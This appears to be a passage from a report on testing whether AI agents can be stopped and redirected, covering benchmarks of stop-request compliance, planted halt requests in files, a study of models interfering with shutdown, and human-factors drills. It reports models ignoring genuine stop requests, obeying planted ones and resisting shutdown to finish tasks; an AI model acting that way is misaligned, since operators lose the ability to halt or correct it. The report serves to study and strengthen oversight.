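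Biyani and colleagues measured both in a smaller set of runs, where they sent the same six requests as plain text without the signature check. They reported that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because the runs without the check counted as non-compliant every reply that did not stop, defer or reject, while the main trials left out empty and malformed replies. The first two columns of figures below show the share of trials without a registered stop for both sets of runs.

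The last column comes from separate runs in which the researchers planted the emergency-halt request in files and query results that the agent read while working. Each model encountered 32 planted requests, and stopping was the wrong response.

| Terminal-Bench 2 | Missed stops with the check (%) | Missed stops without it (%) | False stops without it (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
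| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |

On this measure, removing the check still made six of the seven models worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved considerably, perhaps because it had trouble with the longer list of permitted replies. Most of the new failures were silent. In 77% of the non-compliant replies across both benchmarks, the model did not stop, defer or reject the request.

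Broadly, the models that missed the fewest genuine requests obeyed the most planted ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents unable to verify the source of a request can avoid one kind of error only by making more of the other. Which model is better therefore depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose that genuine and planted requests are equally common and that a missed stop is c times as bad as a false one. The expected harm per pair of requests, measured in false stops, is then 0.04c + 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.23c + 0.03 for Fable 5, so Gemini is the better choice when c is above about 4. If planted requests are a tenth as common as genuine ones, that threshold falls to about 0.4.

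This calculation mixes six wordings for genuine requests with one wording for planted requests. When the researchers sent the emergency halt as a genuine request without the check, Fable 5 missed 4% of about 50 requests and Gemini missed none, so Gemini would be preferable only if c were at least about 20. Kimi K3 also missed none, and it obeyed only 5 of the 32 planted copies. So the trade-off is weaker than the pooled rates suggest, at least for this wording, and some models handle both kinds of request fairly well. The samples are small, and a few different replies would change the figures.

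A signature check should make a model less likely to ignore genuine stop requests or obey forged ones, since it gives the model a reliable way to tell them apart. The experiment supports this only for genuine requests. The main trials included no forged requests, so they did not measure the false-stop rate with the check available. The check also helps only if the model uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for it in 6.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2 but stopped in almost every trial, which suggests that it might stop for a forgery too. Testers could find out by adding requests with no signature, requests signed with the wrong key, and requests with a genuine signature copied from an earlier task.

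A program that can verify that a stop request is genuine can also carry out the stop. Waiting for the model to agree adds a step that can fail. For a plain stop, the controller could check the signature and revoke the agent's passwords itself, and the tests in the previous section would then apply. The model's response still matters for instructions that no simple program can carry out, such as leaving one server alone.

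### How much the instructions matter

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, showed how much a compliance rate can shift when only the instructions change. Palisade Research had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several generations old. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. On its third request, it received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. To comply, the model had to make that next request immediately, before submitting any answers.

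With the original instructions, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must allow it. When they added that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, compliance reached 100% of 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when the message also said that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run with the clarified instructions, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied in every run where the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

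Some of the low figures are due to the strict test oracle, which counted any action other than the next request as non-compliance, including an attempt to save results first. The model also failed when it issued no command, which it sometimes did, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The final instructions therefore told the model to keep making requests as well as stating the priority, so the rise from 84% to 100% does not isolate the effect of either change.

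Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation. If the model valued its own survival, it should have resumed resisting when threatened with being wiped, but it didn't. The model's written reasoning also supported this conclusion. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, it included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. In the comments on the post, a team member compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

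A critic in the same discussion argued that this missed the point. Shutdown interferes with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to find reasons to avoid it. Researchers call this instrumental reasoning, because staying on is a means to something else. On this view, the experiment shows a model that reasons this way but currently gives explicit instructions more weight. An instruction to allow shutdown removes one symptom, but the same reasoning could lead to other unwanted actions that nobody thought to forbid. Another commenter doubted that the second set of instructions was unclear, noting that it told the model to allow the shutdown and that 16% of runs still failed.

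The team agreed with the critic that the model was pursuing its assigned task and that shutdown obstructed it, and called clarified wording a "sticking plaster". They disagree about how worrying this is. A member of the team argued that if people can set an AI's goals and limits in plain language, they can rank shutdown above everything else, which makes the problem much easier. The critic replied that a system that works out again in each session that shutdown obstructs its goal is about as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive.

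The experiment gives good evidence about the effect of instructions but little about which explanation is right, because both predict that stating a priority can remove the resistance in one setting. They differ about situations the instructions do not mention, which the experiment did not test. When the team ran another research group's clarified wording in the same setting, it worked less well than the team's own, so even instructions with much the same meaning can produce different rates of resistance.

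Gerson and Aditya, advised by two researchers behind the Google DeepMind post, later recommended in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* that such tests use instructions with a single clear interpretation. If clarifying the priorities removes a behaviour, they attribute it to the ambiguity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a similar criticism of tests that deliberately search for bad behaviour, that much of what they find could also have a harmless explanation.

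This is good advice for studying motives, but in a controllability test the company needs to know whether its server agent will stop under the instructions it actually has. If those instructions are vague and the agent complies 7% of the time, the control has failed, even if the cause is innocent. Testers should therefore record the agent's full instructions as part of the tested configuration and repeat the tests whenever somebody edits those instructions.

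The same point applies to ShutdownMod, whose added instructions list stopping, deferring and rejecting as available replies but don't state that a genuine stop request takes precedence over the task. Some of the non-compliance may come from that omission. Repeating the trials with a sentence stating this priority would show how much, and any remaining failures would be harder to attribute to unclear instructions.

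### Benchmarks with "control" or "interrupt" in the name

A benchmark can be named for controllability but mostly measure something else. Li and colleagues built ControlBench from 900 high-risk tasks in six categories, including attempts to evade monitoring, extract confidential instructions and tamper with software that others rely on. Each task has a goal, a restriction such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions, and an action the agent must not complete. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent makes real progress towards the forbidden action despite the restriction.

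An OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 on a measure that Li and colleagues treat as a "failure-to-yield" rate, where lower is better. Adding a set of publicly available safety skills reduced the score to 0.58, and a system that selects skills automatically gave 0.59. Li and colleagues conclude that these safeguards do not provide reliable control.

The high scores are concerning, but the measure also reflects whether the agent refuses harmful tasks. The researchers generated candidate tasks using methods for tricking models into harmful behaviour, so a well-trained model should decline many of them even without a restriction. An agent that refuses every dangerous task would score a perfect 0 without showing whether it would stop halfway through a harmless one. Comparing 0.63 with 0.58 doesn't separate obedience from refusal, because the restriction applies in both cases and the agent's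 safeguards change. Testers could run each task with and without the restriction and count only the difference as evidence of control. They would also need harmless tasks, like those in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, where an order to stop is the only reason to stop.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, which tests redirection instead of stopping. An agent works on a task on a website, such as an online shop or a map service, and by default a user interrupts it 60% of the way through. The user may add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. The score is the share of 165 tasks in which the agent achieves what the user finally wanted. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral-Large-3 in about 23%.

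Redirection is part of controllability, but this score also depends on skill at the task. An agent that accepts a correction but can't find the right page gets the same failing score as one that ignores the correction. Comparison runs in which the agent never received the message help separate these cases. On tasks where the user corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without the message, so success is good evidence that the agent used it. Success without the message was considerably more common on tasks where the user withdrew a detail, so an agent could ignore the user and still pass. A more direct test would check whether any action after the interruption conflicts with the new instruction, regardless of whether the agent finishes the task.

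In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models while they were reasoning about maths and programming problems. A hard interruption inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and prompts the model for an answer. A soft interruption is an instruction to hurry, and an update changes the problem. The researchers measured whether the final answer was correct and how much text the model produced after the interruption.

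Accuracy is a poor measure of control here, and a model can even score higher by disobeying a hard interruption. On difficult problems, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. Models forced to answer maths problems immediately tended to give shorter, less accurate replies. The length of the output after the interruption comes closer to measuring whether a model stopped. With soft interruptions, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers. They had obeyed the request to hurry, perhaps too literally, but an accuracy score counts this as a failure.

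Updates come closest to a test of redirection, because Wu and colleagues designed each one so that the model could not reach the correct answer without it. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when updates arrived late, often because the model treated the new information as unreliable and continued with the old problem. The drop disappeared on the easier maths problems and shrank on the harder ones when they added a sentence, written in the model's voice, falsely claiming to have verified the update. Anyone able to insert an update could insert that sentence too, but they tested only useful updates, so their results don't show how often the sentence would make a model accept a false one.

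## Non-functional tests of speed, reliability, load, ease of use and security

A stop command can work every time and still take effect too late to prevent damage. A non-functional test needs a numerical pass mark, because a tester can't tell whether a system meets a requirement to stop "quickly".

### Speed

The delay that matters runs from when the agent starts doing something wrong to when it reaches a safe state. In that time, somebody has to detect the problem, decide to act and send the command, and then the agent has to halt. Suppose the server agent starts deleting the wrong files at four operations a second. The engineer takes 20 seconds to notice and react, and the stop mechanism takes another half a second.

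| Part of the delay | Seconds | Further operations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 48 |
| Decision | 8 | 32 |
| Transmission | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Halting | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 20.5 | 82 |

A test that starts the clock when the tester presses "stop" records half a second and two deletions, but misses the other 80 that happen before anyone sends the command. Doubling the speed of the stop mechanism would prevent one deletion, whereas an alarm that cut detection time from 12 seconds to two would prevent 40.

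The company should set the pass mark according to how much harm it can accept. If its backups can restore up to 100 deleted files, the whole delay may last at most 25 seconds. Testers can measure the delay by making the agent start deleting dummy files at a time the engineer doesn't know in advance, then checking the servers' logs.

The average delay can hide the worst cases. Suppose the engineer reacts in 15 seconds in 95 of 100 trials, but takes 115 seconds in the other five because he or she has left the desk. The mean delay is still 20 seconds, with a mean of 82 further operations, but each of the five slow trials allows 462 deletions, far more than the backups can restore. The mean would be a fair measure if every deletion did the same harm. Here the harm jumps after the hundredth, so the company should instead set a limit for a high percentile, for example by requiring 99% of stops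 to happen within 25 seconds. These results would fail because only 95% met that limit.

High percentiles take many trials to measure. A set of 20 trials has an 82% chance of containing none of the slowest 1% of stops. Testers also have to time the whole sequence, because the 99th percentiles of the separate parts do not add up to the 99th percentile of the total. If an engineer never responds, the trial should count as a failure, because leaving it out would make the control look faster than it is.

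### How long people take to take over

Researchers have measured the human part of the delay most thoroughly in automated driving. They define take-over time as the time from a request or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean take-over times for the 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied more, since each of these means is an average over a group.

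Across the studies, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so the longest times do not necessarily show how fast they can respond. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds on average. Other differences are more useful to a designer. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

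Zhang and colleagues warn that outliers determine the risk of a collision, and that their data cannot establish a safe time limit. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency. The reported mean times also leave out drivers who never reacted, so they are too low. For the server agent, the effect of practice matters most. An engineer's response in the fifth drill of an afternoon is a poor guide to their response to a real alarm, so testers should report the first unannounced drill separately.

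Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) recorded much slower responses when they let people nap in a driving simulator and then sounded an alarm, without putting them under time pressure. Across 33 drives by nine people, switching off the automation took a minute and a half on average and about three and a half minutes at most. The server agent could carry out 840 operations in that time. The study is small, but a napping driver is probably a better comparison than an alert one for an on-call engineer who is asleep and also has to reach a console.

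A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that alerts shortened take-over times by about 65% and head-up displays by about 15%. It also linked heavier traffic to faster take-overs, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that traffic slowed drivers by about half a second. Because studies disagree even on the effect of traffic, a company should measure its own staff's take-over times instead of relying on published figures.

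Regulators have still had to choose how long to give a driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. When such a car reaches its limits, it issues a request for the driver to take over, and it must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally brings it to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

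Ten seconds is well above the average in Zhang and colleagues' data but far too short for a driver waking from a nap. The United Nations rules therefore require the car to monitor the driver. The car must warn the driver unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

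The car has to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to react, and it stops itself if the driver has not done so within ten seconds, so safety does not depend on every driver reacting in time. Under the rules, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car that held 130 km/h throughout the ten seconds would therefore need about nine more seconds to stop, and would travel more than 500 metres after the request.

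The server agent could use the same design. If an alarm sounds two seconds after the first wrong deletion and the control software pauses the agent whenever nobody answers within ten seconds, the agent can carry out at most about 50 further operations, even if the engineer is asleep. This removes the slowest human responses from the time budget, but only for problems that the alarm detects.

### Reliability

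Some controls sit unused for months. Suppose the company installs a relay, an electrically operated switch, that can cut the agent's network connection. If the relay sticks, nobody will notice until the next test or emergency. The usual measure of reliability for such a device is its average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the control has to work.

This probability follows from two numbers, the failure rate λ (failures per hour) and the time T between tests (in hours). Assume that each test finds any failure and that technicians repair it at once. As long as λT is small, the chance that the relay fails between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average a relay that fails stays stuck for half of it. A demand that arrives at a random moment therefore finds the relay stuck with a probability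 of about

λT / 2.

At 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, or about one in 57 years, a relay tested yearly (T = 8,760) has a probability of failure on demand of 8.8 × 10⁻³, or roughly one demand in 114. Testing it monthly (T = 730) lowers this to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one demand in 1,370. If the company allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands, the relay meets this limit with monthly tests but not with yearly ones. A single functional test would almost certainly find the relay working in either case.

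The result depends heavily on the test finding every failure. Suppose the monthly test checks that the relay receives its signal but not that its contacts open, and so misses one failure in ten. Those failures remain until technicians replace the relay after ten years. They alone contribute 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³, so the incomplete monthly test is no better than a complete yearly one.

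Shared causes of failure limit the benefit of adding a second relay. If either relay can cut the connection and they fail independently, the average probability that both are stuck is (λT)² / 3, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ with yearly tests. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts, shared failures contribute 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than the independent ones.

Frequent automatic checks can shorten T from months to seconds for the faults they detect. The United Nations rules require a lane-keeping system to check itself continuously for failures, and drivers can't switch it on unless the check succeeds. The company's control software could send a test signal to the relay every minute, but only a full test, which interrupts the connection, would show that the contacts open.

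The formula suits hardware whose parts fail at random and at a fairly steady rate, where a test reveals the failure and a repair makes the device as good as new. A language model does not wear out between tests. Whether it obeys a typed request depends on the context, and a context that produces a failure in December would probably have produced one in January. In ShutdownMod, one model's failure rate varied more than tenfold when only the wording of the request changed. An hourly rate λ cannot describe this, and halving the test interval would not make the model more likely to comply.

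Testers should estimate a model's failures per demand and repeat the tests after each change, not at fixed intervals. A second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it will tend to fail on the same inputs. Bugs in conventional control software are more like a model's failures than a relay's, since they are present from installation.

### Load

A control may meet its time limit when the system is under light load but miss it under heavy load. This matters because the fault that makes it necessary to stop the system may also cause the heavy load.

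In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders that reached this server activated an old function that no longer counted the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes.

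Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved abnormally. Staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the servers sending the orders. The firm's main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading volume was high, which the SEC found made its reports inaccurate. The lack of a halting procedure probably mattered more than the slow monitor, because staff with an accurate display would still have had no procedure to follow. The monitor is still a useful example for testers because it may have worked well on ordinary days but became unreliable at high volume, when people needed it.

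The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the UK version as of January 2026 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading. The firm's monitoring must also produce alerts within five seconds of an event.

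If the server agent's busiest second in six months contained ten operations, the equivalent test would run at 20 operations a second. This allows for ordinary growth, but a runaway program may far exceed twice its previous peak. A tougher test replaces the model with the stand-in program, which issues commands faster and faster while the tester sends "stop" at each rate and records the delay. Suppose the delay first exceeds the limit at 200 operations a second. The control software can then limit the commands it passes on to, say, 50 a second, which keeps the agent below the load at which its stop becomes too slow. The European Commission rules include a related safeguard that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member switches it back on.

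People can be overloaded too. If one engineer supervises 50 agents and a faulty update makes them all malfunction at once, stopping them one by one at 20 seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, during which the agents would carry out about 102,000 more operations. A single command that stopped all of them after 20.5 seconds would reduce this to 4,100. Alms and Wagner simulated a similar problem on motorways, where many automated cars hand control back to their drivers. Even successful handovers disturbed the traffic, and the disturbances could accumulate when traffic was dense. They studied staggering the handover requests, but a company can stagger only requests that can wait. It needs the single command for emergencies, and testers should try it on all 50 agents at once.

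### Ease of use

A control also has to work for somebody who is tired, new or in a hurry. Testers can measure this by telling engineers to stop a particular agent and recording how often they operate the right control correctly within the time limit. Because the tester gives the order, the test does not measure whether the engineers would have decided to intervene, which is a matter for validation. The participants should be the people who will use the console, including the newest, rather than its designers.

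The kind of error matters as well as the number. An engineer may press "pause" instead of "stop", stop the wrong agent, or walk away while the console is still waiting for a confirmation. The last two are especially dangerous because the engineer believes the problem is over.

Suppose engineers make one of these errors in six of 200 trials, or 3%. The total chance that a stop through the relay fails is then about 3.9% if the company tests the relay yearly and about 3.1% if it tests monthly. If the company wants a much lower chance of failure, redesigning the console will help more than testing the relay more often.

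Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 AI agent systems and identified controls for interruption and takeover as one of six common features of their interfaces. They point out that the effect of such controls depends on whether the system aborts, finishes or reverses actions already in progress. An engineer cannot tell which of these will happen from a button labelled "stop". After each trial, testers could therefore ask the engineer what the agent did with its last step and compare the answer with the servers' logs. A wrong answer counts as an error even if the agent stopped, because the engineer may then try to repair an undamaged database. Feng and colleagues recommend that policymakers work with outside evaluators to check whether interface controls behave as expected.

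A control can also be too easy to use. Under the United Nations rules, the control that switches off a lane-keeping system must stay visible to the driver whenever the system is active. It must also guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. Testers of a stop control should therefore count accidental stops during ordinary work as well as failed attempts to stop the system in drills.

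Ease of use also covers the information that prompts people to act. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that identified the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The risk monitor displayed positions without their limits, so anyone watching had to remember the limits. A functional test would have confirmed that both systems delivered information, but a trial with the actual staff would probably have shown that it did not reach them in a usable form.

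### Security

Security tests repeat the measurements while someone deliberately interferes. To test authentication, testers count the commands that the control software accepts from unauthorised people and those it rejects from authorised people. They can send altered commands, copies of old commands and commands with expired credentials. To pass, the software must normally accept no unauthorised commands.

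Testers measure availability by counting how many genuine stop commands get through within the time limit while other traffic floods the control channel or part of the network is down. The control channel should share as little as possible with the agent it controls. Suppose engineers log in to the console through a server that the agent maintains. Every functional test passes because that server is running during the tests. If the agent then damages the server, nobody can log in to stop it. Testers can find this fault by switching off each service the console relies on, one at a time, and trying to stop the agent.

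The people are also part of the channel. The European Commission rules require trading firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency. A company could test its arrangements by calling the engineer on duty at three in the morning.

### Cost of control and conflicts between the qualities

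ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources spent on controlling an AI system, including time, space, energy and materials, together with the external effects of doing so, including side effects on the environment. For the server agent, the cost of a stop might be an hour of an engineer's time, the delayed updates and a database left half moved. Testers should record these costs in every trial, because engineers may hesitate to use a stop with high costs even if it meets all the other pass marks.

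The choice between a fast stop and an orderly one also depends on the consequences of each. The trading rules require a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately and to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly market conditions. For the server agent, a category 1 stop could combine the two by blocking new operations immediately and then completing the rest of the shutdown, with a separate time limit for each step.

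Improving one quality often worsens another. If the company requires a password and a code from a phone before every stop, the agent can perform 60 more operations in the extra 15 seconds. The total rises from 82 to 142, so the control is no longer fast enough. The company could instead have engineers log in fully at the start of a shift, require the code again only for commands that start or resume work, and leave "stop" as a double press. A stranger who reached the unlocked console could then stop the agent but not restart it, and an unauthorized stop is usually less harmful than an unauthorized restart.

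Testing can reduce protection. Suppose each full test disables the relay for an hour while the agent keeps working. With a test every T hours, the fraction of time the relay is unavailable is about λT/2 + 1/T. More frequent tests reduce the first term and increase the second, and the sum is smallest when T = √(2/λ), which is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even then, the relay is unavailable for 0.2% of the time, twice the pass mark of one in 1,000. Daily tests would leave the agent without this control for more than 4% of the time. The company could instead pause the agent during each test, but the lost work would add to the cost of control.

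Because of these conflicts, results from separate tests can mislead. The stop mechanism might take half a second on a quiet network with an engineer already logged in, and withstand a flood of traffic in another test that nobody timed. The company would learn more from an unannounced night drill in which the login rules apply, the agent issues commands at its maximum rate, and the stop mechanism has to meet all the pass marks at once.

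## Validation of the controls with the people who use them

The ease-of-use trials began with an order to stop a particular agent, but in ordinary use nobody gives that order. The engineer has to notice that something is wrong, judge that it justifies a stop, find the right control and believe they are allowed to use it. A control can pass every verification test and still fail if any of these steps goes wrong, so validation has to include the people who will use it.

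### Working controls that failed their purpose

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to *The Law of Stop*, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but no rider pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

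Nothing in this account suggests that the button was faulty, and an inspector who pressed it that morning would probably have seen the escalator stop. But the button was meant to let a bystander free a trapped rider, and for that the bystander has to think they are allowed to stop the escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reported that the transit authority later told the public that anyone can press the red button in an emergency. The authority also ran a campaign to remind riders.

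In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. One incident is not enough to credit the campaign, and riders may have learned just as much from news of the first death.

Publicizing a control also carries a risk of misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs for them only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

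On 25 August 2013, smoke entered a London Underground train as it was leaving Holland Park station, and passengers used the control provided, the emergency alarms. According to the *Rail Accident Report* (2014) by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the first alarm stopped the train with some of its doors still at the platform, but the driver did not open them for four minutes. Meanwhile, around 13 passengers, including children, climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages. Fear had spread because passengers perceived little or no response to the alarm.

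The alarm stopped the train, which is what a functional test would have checked. But the passengers wanted help, and from inside a smoky carriage with its doors shut, they could not tell whether anyone had received their signal. An engineer who presses "stop" and sees no change on the console is in much the same position, and may start pulling out cables.

RAIB recommended reviewing the alarm's design on that type of train, using good practice in ergonomics. *Recommendation(s) Status* lists this recommendation as implemented, after London Underground carried out a review and proposed no further action. In May 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of a train at Clapham Common because they feared a fire. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) found that staff lacked the procedures and training to manage such a situation,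 and that London Underground might not have retained the lessons of Holland Park. The "implemented" status showed only that the review had been done, and was not evidence that passengers would get a better response next time.

Training and authority do not guarantee that people will use a control. When a landing approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway, the crew must break off the landing and climb away. This is called a go-around. Pilots know how to do it and don't need anyone's permission, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation research cited in *The Law of Stop*.

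The figure doesn't prove that crews judge badly 97% of the time, because most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing and the rule may demand more go-arounds than safety requires. Either way, the rule isn't giving the intended protection. A company that tells its engineers to stop the server agent "whenever it exceeds its task" should expect similar behavior and measure how often the engineers stop the agent when it does.

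### Designing the exercise

Validation starts from a written statement of intended use, which is broader than a requirement for the stop command. For the server agent, the intended use might be for one engineer, on any shift and with other work to do, to stop the agent before it causes damage the company cannot repair, and otherwise to leave it running. The engineer must therefore notice the problem and decide whether to stop the agent, and an unnecessary stop is a failure.

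The participants should include people other than the console's regular users. *The Law of Stop* describes a hypothetical agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. That oven would pass a trial limited to adult account holders. The trial of the server agent should therefore also include the contractors who cover holidays and anyone who might see the damage without access to the console.

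Operators also need their normal workload during the test, including the usual false alarms. In 2014, several alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A drill with a single alarm in an otherwise quiet room would probably not have revealed this weakness, because the staff would have had no familiar problem to blame.

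Drills should be rare as well as unannounced. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agent's jobs is harmful, and that engineers stop 90% of the harmful jobs and 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 jobs, they would make 90 correct stops and 1,998 unnecessary ones. About 22 of every 23 stops would be mistakes, and engineers who discover this are likely to become reluctant to press the button. In a trial where half of the jobs were harmful, the same engineers would make 45 correct stops for every unnecessary one. They would have no reason to hesitate, so the trial would overstate how often they intervene in practice.

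The company should set its acceptance criteria before the first drill, because afterwards people will be tempted to excuse each failure individually. They might point out that one engineer was on the phone and another thought a colleague was dealing with the incident, but both situations occur in normal work, so these failures should count. The criteria should also set a maximum number of failures for each kind of incident, because a good average could hide one kind that nobody ever catches.

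Some incidents are too dangerous to stage on live servers, so the exercise needs a simulation, and the simulation needs checking too. One check compares behaviour that occurs in both settings. If engineers typically acknowledge a routine alarm after 40 seconds on a real shift but after eight seconds in the simulator, they are more alert in the simulator, and its results will be too favourable. The staged faults should also resemble real ones. To check this, experienced engineers could try to tell recordings of staged incidents from recordings of real ones. If they can do so easily, the participants may be reacting to the staging.

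### An exercise for the server agent

The company could add a few replica servers, filled with dummy files, to the console that engineers already use. Twelve engineers would each face five staged incidents in random order, one a month, during ordinary shifts. They would agree to the programme in advance but would not be told the dates.

| Staged incident | Correct response | Weakness it could reveal |
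|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the wrong files and an alarm sounds | Stop it within 25 seconds | Slow or hesitant response to a clear warning |
| The agent switches off backups on one server an hour, with no alarm | Intervene before the fifth server | Failure to notice gradual damage |
| The agent deletes a large archive with a manager's approval | Leave it running | Unnecessary stops |
| "Stop" works, but the console display freezes | Confirm the stop in the servers' logs | Confusion when a control gives no feedback |
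| A contractor without console access reports damage by phone | Check the report and stop the agent | A gap between the person who sees the damage and the person who can act |

The second incident matters because an agent's behaviour can be harmful even if no single step is alarming, so an engineer who checks each action separately could approve all of them. *The Law of Stop* describes this kind of drift as the more common failure in realistic settings.

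The criteria might require a correct response from at least 11 of the 12 engineers in the first incident and at least nine in the second, with no more than one unnecessary stop in the third. With only 12 trials of each incident, a failure rate of one in ten would produce no failures 28% of the time. Engineers also talk to one another, so the company should vary the details between drills.

After each drill, an interviewer should ask the engineer what they saw, what they thought was happening, and whether they thought they were allowed to stop the agent. Two engineers who both fail to press "stop" may need different remedies. One may have missed the deletion and need a better display. The other may have seen it but feared being blamed for interrupting an important job.

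A drill programme may lead an engineer to dismiss a real incident as another drill. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to both and revealing that it was a drill only after the response is complete. It also needs an observer who can call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

Experiments on human oversight mostly test whether people correct an AI's advice, which is easier to study than whether they stop a running agent. The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

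The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%. All groups misclassified nearly one in five images even when the suggestion was correct. Some of the 12 images may have been harder to read, in which case the suggestions account for only part of the drop in accuracy.

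Training in AI may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including its weaknesses. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound advice.

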